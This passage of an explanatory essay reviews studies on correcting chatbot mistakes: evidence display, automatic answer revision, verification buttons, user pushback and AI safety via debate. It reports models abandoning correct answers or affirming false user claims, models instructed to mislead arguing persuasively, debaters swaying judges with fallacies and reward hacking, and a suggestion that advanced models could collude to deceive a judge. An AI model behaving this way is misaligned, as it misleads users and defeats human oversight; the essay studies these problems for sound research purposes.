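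This problem is worse for mistakes than for deliberate deception. In the bunking experiments, one model was told to lie, and there is no reason to expect a second model to repeat its claims. But two chatbots asked about the pool might both guess that bacteria closed it.

### Giving readers the evidence

Readers can sometimes catch a mistake if they see the evidence for the verdict. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people and a small model that was wrong on half of the claims. Each participant saw eight claims with the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. For each claim, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

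Participants used the model's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was correct and 36 percent when it was wrong. They were also more likely to use it when the model was more certain, although the researchers had chosen claims for which the model was no more accurate when it was highly certain.

Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest no real explanation. The explanations made no detectable difference to how often participants followed correct or incorrect verdicts. People liked the explanations, but only 55 to 57 percent of those who saw one opened all the evidence documents, compared with 83 percent of those who didn't.

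Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing, and in which the original passages were a safer aid than explanations. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, everyone could check the explanation against the documents, which may have limited the harm from a bad one. But because every group had the documents, the results don't show how much the documents helped.

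Convenience probably also mattered. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, while in the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10 to 28 percent of the time. A chatbot that prints the key passage next to its verdict may therefore get far more people to check the verdict than one that adds a link. But the passage has to be trustworthy. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable, and some participants judged its credibility by whether it contained statistics, which a chatbot can easily invent.

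As a rough comparison, suppose readers reacted the same way to a checker that is right 90 percent of the time. Of 100 verdicts, they would accept about 66 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so about 5 percent of the verdicts they accepted would be wrong. A second model whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 with the first model's gives about the same error rate. But the readers would also set aside 24 correct verdicts for more research, and they would probably become less careful if they met fewer mistakes.

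## Checks built into the chatbot

A company that runs a chatbot can add its own checks. It can revise an answer before displaying it, put a verification button below it, tell users the right answer later, or train the model to respond well when users object.

### Revising an answer before anyone sees it

Automatic revision can spare the reader the falsehood altogether. In *FactCorrector*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) describe a system from IBM that works in five steps:

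1. A model splits the answer into short claims, each with one piece of information.
2. It rewords each claim to make sense by itself, for example by replacing "it" with "the swimming pool".
3. It writes a search query for each claim, and a program collects text from the top results on Google.
4. A model judges whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages agree with each other. The program combines these judgements into a probability that the claim is true. Above 0.5 it labels the claim true, below 0.5 false, and at exactly 0.5, where every claim starts, unverified.
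5. A model rewrites the answer, correcting the false claims in line with the evidence and removing the unverified ones. The system repeats the process until the answer is accurate enough or stops improving.

If nobody has written online about the closed pool, the claim about legionella stays at 0.5 and the system removes it. The woman is no longer misled, but she doesn't learn why the pool closed. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) describes a more cautious system, which edits a claim only when the evidence conflicts with it. That system would keep the legionella claim, but it would delete fewer true claims that are hard to find online.

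Two early systems, both from around 2023, illustrate the difficulties. Chain-of-verification has a model write questions about its own draft, answer them separately and then revise. Huang (2026) explains in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that this makes the answers depend less on the draft's wording, but that they still come from the same memory. The model can therefore repeat its mistake, just as two different models often make the same one. The other system, RARR, searches for outside evidence and tries to preserve the draft's meaning.

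Huang compares RARR with EFEC, another editor given the same evidence. On one set of questions, a score measuring how well sources supported the text rose by 12.9 points with EFEC and 8.0 with RARR. But EFEC fully preserved the draft's original intent in only 16 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for RARR, so an editor can raise the score by changing what the draft was meant to say.

### Errors removed and errors introduced

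Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested their system on 200 answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Some answers came from people and others from a model that the researchers had told to include errors. Depending on the model that ran the system, evidence supported 62 to 78 percent of claims before revision and 84 to 97 percent afterwards.

These figures probably overstate how well the system works, because the same kind of automatic checker both directed the edits and graded the result. If the checker wrongly rejects a true claim, removing that claim counts as an improvement. People who examined 30 of the revised answers found that the system had corrected 67.4 percent of the false claims but lost 27.7 percent of the correct ones. The original answers averaged 2.3 false claims and 4.4 correct ones, so the typical revision fixed about 1.6 errors and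 lost about 1.2 correct claims. Losing a correct claim does less harm than adding a false one, but losing this many is still a serious drawback.

The researchers also gave the system 100 true claims, each with some evidence for it and some against. An ideal system would have left them all alone. Depending on which of three models it used, the system preserved the meaning of 60 to 87 claims. When the same models revised the claims from memory, without evidence, they preserved the meaning of only 17 to 30. IBM's system made little difference to a set of history answers that were already about 90 percent accurate, and most rival methods made those answers less accurate. When there are fewer errors to find, a larger share of the edits fall on true claims, as with warnings in a mostly accurate news feed.

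*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares ways of fixing a claim once a checker has flagged it. The answers it tested were based on supplied documents, so a claim counted as unsupported if it wasn't in the document, even if it was true. For example, one answer included the sentence "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The document gave the possible prison term but not the arrest date.

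| Repair | Result in the example | Claims kept across 916 answers | Fall in the share of answers judged faulty, according to three different models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | Nothing remains | 62% | 39, 26 and 4 |
| Replace it with text from the document | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." | 72% | 32, 22 and 3 |
| Rewrite it | "She could face 15 years in prison." | 79% | 28, 21 and 2 |

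Deletion scores best on the usual measure, but a system that deleted every answer would get a perfect score. The three models used to judge the results ranked the methods in the same order, but their judgments had little else in common. One of them still flagged problems in nearly every answer after revision.

The checker caught 86 percent of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported. However, the annotators had marked only 40 percent of the claims it flagged, so most of the repairs were probably unnecessary. The system also edited 83.5 percent of the 176 answers in which the annotators had found nothing wrong. The results can't show whether these edits removed errors that the annotators had missed or damaged sound answers. A repair can also fail when the claim really is unsupported. In one text about a restaurant, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the ambience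 with a sentence about the menu.

Both teams used fairly small, openly available models, and stronger ones would probably make fewer unnecessary edits. Neither team measured what readers believed after reading the revised answers. Readers who see only the final version can't tell when the model has removed a true and useful sentence. A company could reduce this risk by marking doubtful claims and letting readers decide whether to believe them, though this only helps if readers look at the marks.

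### The verification button

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a button makes people doubt a false answer. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared selection and got a false answer. One of the answers was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

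Participants saw one of four versions of the assistant. One had no check, and another had a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third had a button that participants could press to see whether evidence backed the answer, and in the fourth they had to press the button to continue. The researchers also varied how conversational the assistant was.

People found the false answers more credible when the assistant was chattier. Liao and Sundar attribute this to chattiness weakening the impression that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. The warning icon alone didn't offset this effect. Trust fell only among people who pressed a verification button, and nearly half of those given the option pressed it.

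Comparing people who chose to press the button with people who didn't is a poor way to measure its effect. Suppose half of users rate the credibility of an answer at 40 out of 100, the other half rate it at 80, and only the doubters press the button. Even if the button leads to a blank page, those who pressed it will trust the answer 40 points less than those who didn't. The bias can also go the other way, as it may have among people who chose to open ChatGPT's fact-checks in the headline experiment by DeVerna and colleagues.

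A fair comparison is between everyone who had the optional button, whether or not they used it, and everyone who had no check. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should have been equally sceptical to begin with. If pressing the button lowers trust by 20 points and half the people with the button press it, that group's average trust falls by 10 points.

Comparing people who had to use the check with people who had no check is also fair, because the first group includes trusting people who would have ignored an optional button. The difference between the groups shows the effect of verification when nobody can skip it. McVerry's description of the results seems to cover both the required and the optional button. If so, the finding doesn't depend only on people who were already suspicious.

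In daily use, a required check would slow down every answer, including the correct ones, and people would probably learn to press the button without reading. An optional button avoids these problems, but about half of users don't press it, and perhaps many more wouldn't outside an experiment.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results don't show whether the button helped participants tell true answers from false ones. The researchers also tested the button under ideal conditions, because they already knew that the answers were false. A button in real use would depend on a checker that sometimes makes mistakes.

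### Showing people the right answers

A button deals with one answer at a time, but people might also learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. In one, 420 students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. About half then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

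In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

| Students who gave up their correct answer | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Had not seen them | 38% | 48% |

Students who had seen the correct answers relied much less on the assistant that was always wrong. Among students who had not seen them, it persuaded 48 percent. The helpful assistant persuaded 38 percent, and the difference could be due to chance.

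But feedback also did harm. Students whose feedback had shown the assistant to be right four times accepted its first mistake 67 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent of those who had received no feedback. Most real chatbots are right far more often than they are wrong, so their users are closer to the first group. Feedback may therefore make these users more likely to accept a chatbot's occasional mistakes, even though it protects people from a bad assistant.

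The students who got no feedback resisted some of the assistant's false arguments. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. Yet resisting those arguments didn't make them trust it less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

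Feedback also protects people less when they are unsure of the answer, which is when they are most likely to ask a chatbot. In another of the experiments, the last conversation was about a question the student had little confidence in answering. Even after seeing the assistant make four mistakes in a row, 61 percent chose its answer. These students rated it as unreliable but still followed its advice. They also couldn't tell that it had instructions to mislead them and wasn't just making mistakes.

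The assistant persuaded students partly through its arguments. Half of the 420 students had a conversation with it, and the other half got only a one-line hint with no reasons. After four wrong hints and feedback on each, 6 percent of the hint group gave up their correct answer, compared with 21 percent of those who had a conversation.

The last experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Across all the conversations, people ended up choosing the model's answer 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's 65 percent. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94 percent of those talking to the model guessed correctly. Everyone received feedback. The advisers were right in either all or half of the first four conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a human adviser who was always wrong.

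A good record made the model more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisers. In the final conversation, the model persuaded 90 percent of people if it had been right every time and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers had to defend answers they may not have understood, so a weak explanation could have undone the benefit of a good record. The model also wrote messages about four times as long as theirs, an advantage it had in the persuasion contests too.

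This kind of feedback is hard to build into a chatbot, because a company that already had the right answer would display it. The company could still notify users when it later finds a mistake in an old conversation. Users find out for themselves whether some answers are right, such as whether code runs, but the woman who asked about the pool might never find out.

### Telling the chatbot that it is wrong

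Users can also object to an answer themselves. A good model would then correct its mistakes and keep its correct answers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tests both behaviors in two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model answered trivia questions, received one of four scripted objections and answered again. When the first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one 41.8 and 43.1 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they corrected it only about 13 percent of the time.

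Suppose such a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and a user objects to every answer. It will abandon about 21 correct answers and fix about 6 or 7 wrong ones. At these rates, objecting to every answer improves the results only if the model was initially right less than about 24 percent of the time. A user who objects mainly to wrong answers will do better, but needs some idea of which ones are wrong.

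Larger models have done much better, even some released years ago. Digital Trends describes a University of Arizona study of seven older models, in which researchers repeated 100 false statements up to 50 times in the same conversation. GPT-3.5 agreed with the false statements in 12.3 percent of its replies, GPT-4o in less than 1 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08 percent. DeepSeek-R1 agreed 1 percent of the time when the researchers repeated the statements and 22.2 percent when they argued for them, although its frequent sarcasm made some replies hard to classify.

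The researchers also gave the models a second chance at statements they had got wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their mistakes, while GPT-3.5 corrected only 32 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made only four mistakes and corrected none of them.

A persistent user can still talk a chatbot into accepting a falsehood. For *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They tried to talk the models out of five facts, such as that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, without offering evidence against them. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user persuaded each model that it was the user's friend and that friends trust each other. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o eventually wrote that the Earth is flat, after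 the user pointed out that the models couldn't personally verify their scientific sources.

These examples come from the older group of models. Some newer models resisted for longer and rejected tactics that had worked before, but the researchers still found ways to make models give up these facts or suspend judgement. The results show that a model's eventual agreement is poor evidence that the user was right, but not how often an ordinary user would succeed, because the researchers were looking for any argument that worked.

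Models instructed to mislead are harder to get an admission from. Jones and colleagues counted how often their assistants gave up the position they were told to defend. When the assistant was arguing for a falsehood and the participant had disagreed from the start, it conceded 11 percent of the time. Nearly half of all concessions came from one puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The assistant had to argue that the starter reaches half its day-10 size on day 5, but it actually does so on day 9. GPT-5, the newer of the two models, never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had removed the sourdough puzzle by then. Objecting may therefore work least well against chatbots instructed to mislead.

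### When the user brings the falsehood

Sometimes the false claim comes from the user, and a model that goes along with it produces a misleading output. In Stuff (2026), a researcher describes conversations with five leading models about 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. The researchers casually mentioned scenes that didn't exist, including one that referred to Hitler, and said how much they loved them. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that models could recognise a claim as false and still affirm and elaborate on it when a user kept nudging them.

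*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) looks at the ways models object to false statements. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Qwen 3.5, on such statements in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned the statement while asking for search terms or papers on the subject.

The models objected in some way to 65.3 percent of the statements that users mentioned in passing. The objections were often indirect, such as calling a false statement an oversimplification. Of all replies to these prompts, 29.4 percent combined an objection with praise or agreement, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the share was 60.1 percent. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained the objection.

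In an experiment with 300 people, indirect objections mostly failed. Participants rated the accuracy of a false statement, read a model's reply to it and rated the statement again. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 28.7 percent after an indirect objection. Chinese speakers responded only to replies that began with agreement and then objected indirectly. The Chinese speakers were also more educated, so language or culture may not explain the difference.

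The participants' task was to pick search terms out of the reply, and many probably skimmed past the objection. Real students looking for study material might do the same. A chatbot that detects a user's mistake should therefore point it out plainly, and probably in the first line.

The researchers also tried to fix this by making each reply begin with "Wait a minute". The models then objected to false statements more often, and in English some did so about as often as when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. But they also objected to more true statements. Users can get some of the same benefit by asking a neutral question. If the woman has heard about the legionella from a neighbour, she will probably get a clearer answer by asking whether the story is true than by asking how to protect her children.

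## Two models argue in front of a judge

A correction usually comes after people have started to believe a falsehood. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge hears both before deciding, so the rebuttal comes before the judge has had time to become convinced of the falsehood.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models. They expected models to produce answers too difficult for people to check. If people then reward whichever answer looks best, they may train models to look right instead of being right. A debate works like this:

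1. Both models receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. In most experiments, researchers assign one model the right answer and the other a wrong one.
3. The models take turns making short statements for their own answer and against the other.
4. A judge who knows less than the models picks a winner.
5. In training, the winner gains what the loser loses.

Most experiments leave out the training and just measure how often judges pick the right answer. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. That model argues for the wrong answer half the time, and no opponent points out its mistakes. The judge is in much the same position as the woman who has only the chatbot's word about the pool.

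Consultancy is easy to beat, because an adviser that is wrong half the time is much worse than an ordinary chatbot. Judges who see a debate should also do better than judges who answer without help.

### Why a lie might be easier to refute than to tell

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while an opponent needs to find only one part that fails.

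One of their examples involves counting prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Suppose a model claims that there are 19 primes between 1 and 64, when there are 18. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all 64. The opponent asks the model for a separate count for each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 19, so at least one of them is false. The opponent points to a false count, and the model has to split that half in the same way.

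| Range in dispute | Liar's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33 to 64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49 to 64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49 to 56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49 to 52 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 to 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

The judge now only has to check whether 49 is prime, and it isn't, because 7 × 7 = 49. Doubling the range adds one step, so exposing a lie about the first trillion numbers would take about 40 steps. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would need.

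Ordinary questions don't divide so neatly, but a debate can still narrow them. If one model claims that bacteria caused the pool's closure, its opponent can ask for the inspection report, and the dispute may then depend on whether that report exists. Other questions can't be reduced to anything a judge can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of choosing between two immigration policies, where a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

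### Arguments too long to check

The opponent in the prime example always knew which half of the range to attack. A dishonest model can prevent this by splitting an easy question into many difficult ones. Both models may then know that the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it. The honest model can only guess where the mistake is, and a judge who hears no specific objection may well side with the dishonest one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that such arguments had already appeared in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

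In their solution, one model, the prover, still splits its argument into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the two debate that claim in the same way. If neither can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each step a 99 percent probability of being true. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. The argument then doesn't establish its conclusion, and the prover can't defend it because it can't show that the estimator's probability for any particular step is wrong.

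Some sound arguments fail too. A valid argument with 100 steps would also drop to 37 percent if the estimator put the probability of each step one percentage point too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success only when the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities. Without a stable argument, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. Several separate lines of evidence are more likely to pass this test than one long chain.

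Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in an early version of the main theorem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since presented a simpler method that covers the same problems and gives stronger guarantees. Both results concern idealised debaters, but the idea may also help a corrector facing a long chatbot answer. The corrector could show that the answer depends on too many uncertain steps, without finding the false one.

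### Debates about stories the judge can't read

The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer to questions about long texts. The arguments didn't help readers choose the right answer.

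The researchers then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen judges had up to five minutes with each text and some key excerpts. They answered 74.8 percent of questions correctly without arguments and 72.2 percent after reading the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers gave them a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the arguments still made no difference. The judges could search the text themselves, so the arguments may have added little that they couldn't find there.

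Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used similar questions about science-fiction stories but didn't let the judges read the stories, so the judges had to depend on the debaters. The debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask for more rounds, but this slightly lowered their score. Most of the 19 people who took turns as debaters and judges had debated competitively.

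*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with models as debaters. Each debate had three rounds, and a program again checked the quotations.

| Judges and debaters | Correct without help | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, human debaters | – | 74% | 84% |
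| Michael and colleagues: human judges, GPT-4 debaters | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: human judges, GPT-4 Turbo debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: model judges, GPT-4 Turbo debaters | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate with human debaters beat consultancy by 10 points because judges had trouble catching a liar whom nobody opposed. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. In about half of the mistaken verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent would have had every reason to quote.

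Debate made no such difference with GPT-4, which was a weak debater because it quoted much less new evidence than people did and often repeated itself. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87 percent of the time in those cases, compared with 74 percent when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues got better results from a newer model by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive.

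As Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, model judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Accuracy fell when they made lone consultants more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also reports that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, but that training consultants to persuade did not.

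Judges caused some of the errors themselves by ending the debate too early. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before the debaters could respond. A reader who closes the chat after the first convincing reply makes the same mistake.

The quotations may have been essential. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a plot that made its answer correct, and a judge who hadn't read the story couldn't tell. The woman reading about the pool would have the same problem if two chatbots described different inspection reports and she could open neither.

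### When the judge already has all the information

Hiding a text from the judge makes it easier for debate to help, since she learns something new from every quotation. But an expert and a layperson may also understand the same page differently. Researchers often imitate this gap in expertise by using a weaker model as the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that such a judge may be too weak to follow the arguments, whereas hiding information doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning.

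*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both designs on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. All the judges and debaters were models. Debate beat consultancy on every set. On questions about an article the judge couldn't see, most judges also did better after a debate than without help, but they did best when they were given the article to read.

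When no information was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The weakest and strongest judges both did worse after a debate. The strongest was the same model as the debaters, so it had nothing to learn from them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which debate without hidden information helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

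Kenton and colleagues also tested a model arguing for the answer it would have chosen itself. This is closer to an ordinary chatbot, which is usually right and can't detect its own errors. A model arguing alone convinced judges about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When a second model argued against it, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some right ones. A company that added an opposing model to its chatbot would face the same trade-off.

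An opponent also has to detect the mistake. Two models often share errors, and the debaters in these experiments were often two copies of one model. The researchers avoided this problem by assigning one copy the right answer. If both models give bacteria as the reason the pool closed, neither will argue against it unless assigned the other side. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also raises the possibility that advanced models could cooperate to deceive the judge.

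### Judges with opinions of their own

In 91 percent of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, which were about obscure science-fiction stories, the judge began by giving each answer a 45 to 55 percent chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have views. The judges were 34 Americans with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and they judged claims about, for example, how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. They gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and answered again. The debaters and consultant were GPT-4o, which had reference sources and cited them.

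| Correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. The headline figure for mainstream judges is debate's 15.2-point lead over consultancy, but about half of that lead exists because consultancy made those judges worse. Sceptical judges improved after consultancy too, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them could be due to chance.

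Carro and colleagues tested people on subjects they were unlikely to know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each made three statements of up to 100 words. The five versions of the experiment had 507 participants in total.

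Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy. The gain from debate looks large partly because that group began below the 50 percent that guessing would give on questions with two answers. The two groups ended about 9 points apart, and with roughly 100 people in each, chance could explain that gap. These debates were short, and the debaters had no source text to quote from. The final accuracy of 57.6 percent is far below the 84 and 88 percent that judges reached with verified quotations.

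Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues took a vote among judges, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing. A platform could therefore ask a few readers to judge an exchange separately and then show everyone else the result.

Replacing the human judges with models gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after the debates, but the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma 3 fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Rahman and colleagues had been more optimistic, because GPT-4o judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants were right 78.5 percent of the time after debates. A company can't assume that a model will judge debates well just because people do.

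### Rhetoric and the order of speakers

Style can affect the verdict even when neither side is allowed to invent facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side tried to sway the judge with logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or repeated emphasis on an early point. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story, and could earn a bonus by choosing the real culprit.

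The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified the side using the trick, and those participants chose that side less often than the others did.

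Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This is the opposite of what would happen if people simply believed the last speaker, a worry raised by the bunking experiments. But Liu and colleagues used only four mystery stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The two in which it spoke first may have been easier to solve.

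Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who focused on things like motive. The first group may have been more careful readers to begin with. Still, it would be worth testing whether a prompt to look at the physical evidence helps other judges.

These results weaken the conjecture that lies are easier to refute than to tell. Another reason to doubt it is that, in Jones and colleagues' experiments with a single adviser, arguing for the truth was less of an advantage for models than for people. This may be because people find deliberate deception difficult. If so, the truthful side's advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive, although an opponent could restore some of it.

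Training may add to the problem, because a debater earns its reward by convincing the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate made models less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly. But it also warns that current models will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what they can do. Learning to convince a judge of the true solution was much harder for models than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. This is discouraging for corrections, since people often need a true explanation to replace the false one.

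### When the reader already believes the falsehood

A judge in these experiments knows that one of the two sides is wrong and that she must find out which. Someone who asks a chatbot about a swimming pool expects help, and may have accepted the answer before any opponent appears, which makes her harder to persuade. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate corrected 62 percent of the wrong answers that people had held with low confidence, but only 33 percent of those held with high confidence.

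The same experiment allows a rough comparison between a debate and a one-sided reply, because some consultants happened to argue against the judge's first answer, much as a corrector would. The debate figures below follow from the changes of answer that Rahman and colleagues report.

| | Wrong first answers that people corrected | Right first answers that people abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant arguing against the first answer | 75% | 51% |
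| Debate | 45% | 15% |

One-sided replies corrected far more mistakes than debates did, but they also misled far more people who had been right. Suppose a corrector contradicts 100 people, 90 of whom are wrong. At these rates, one-sided replies would correct about 67 people and mislead 5, while debates would correct about 40 and mislead 1 or 2. If only half of the 100 people were wrong, one-sided replies would correct 37 and mislead 25, while debates would correct 22 and mislead 8. Debates would then have a slightly larger net gain, about 15 people instead of 12.

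On this rough calculation, a corrector that is usually right does more good by arguing its case than by setting up a debate. A debate makes more sense when nobody knows which model to trust, or when talking someone out of a true belief would be especially harmful, as with a patient who is right about her medication.

A weakness of the comparison is that participants had formed their first answers on their own. Someone just misled by a chatbot has already heard one side argued at length, so a reply that argues only the other side completes the debate for her. A fair test, which none of these experiments ran, would give everyone the same two arguments. Some people would read them together, and others would read the false one first, rate their belief, and then read the reply.
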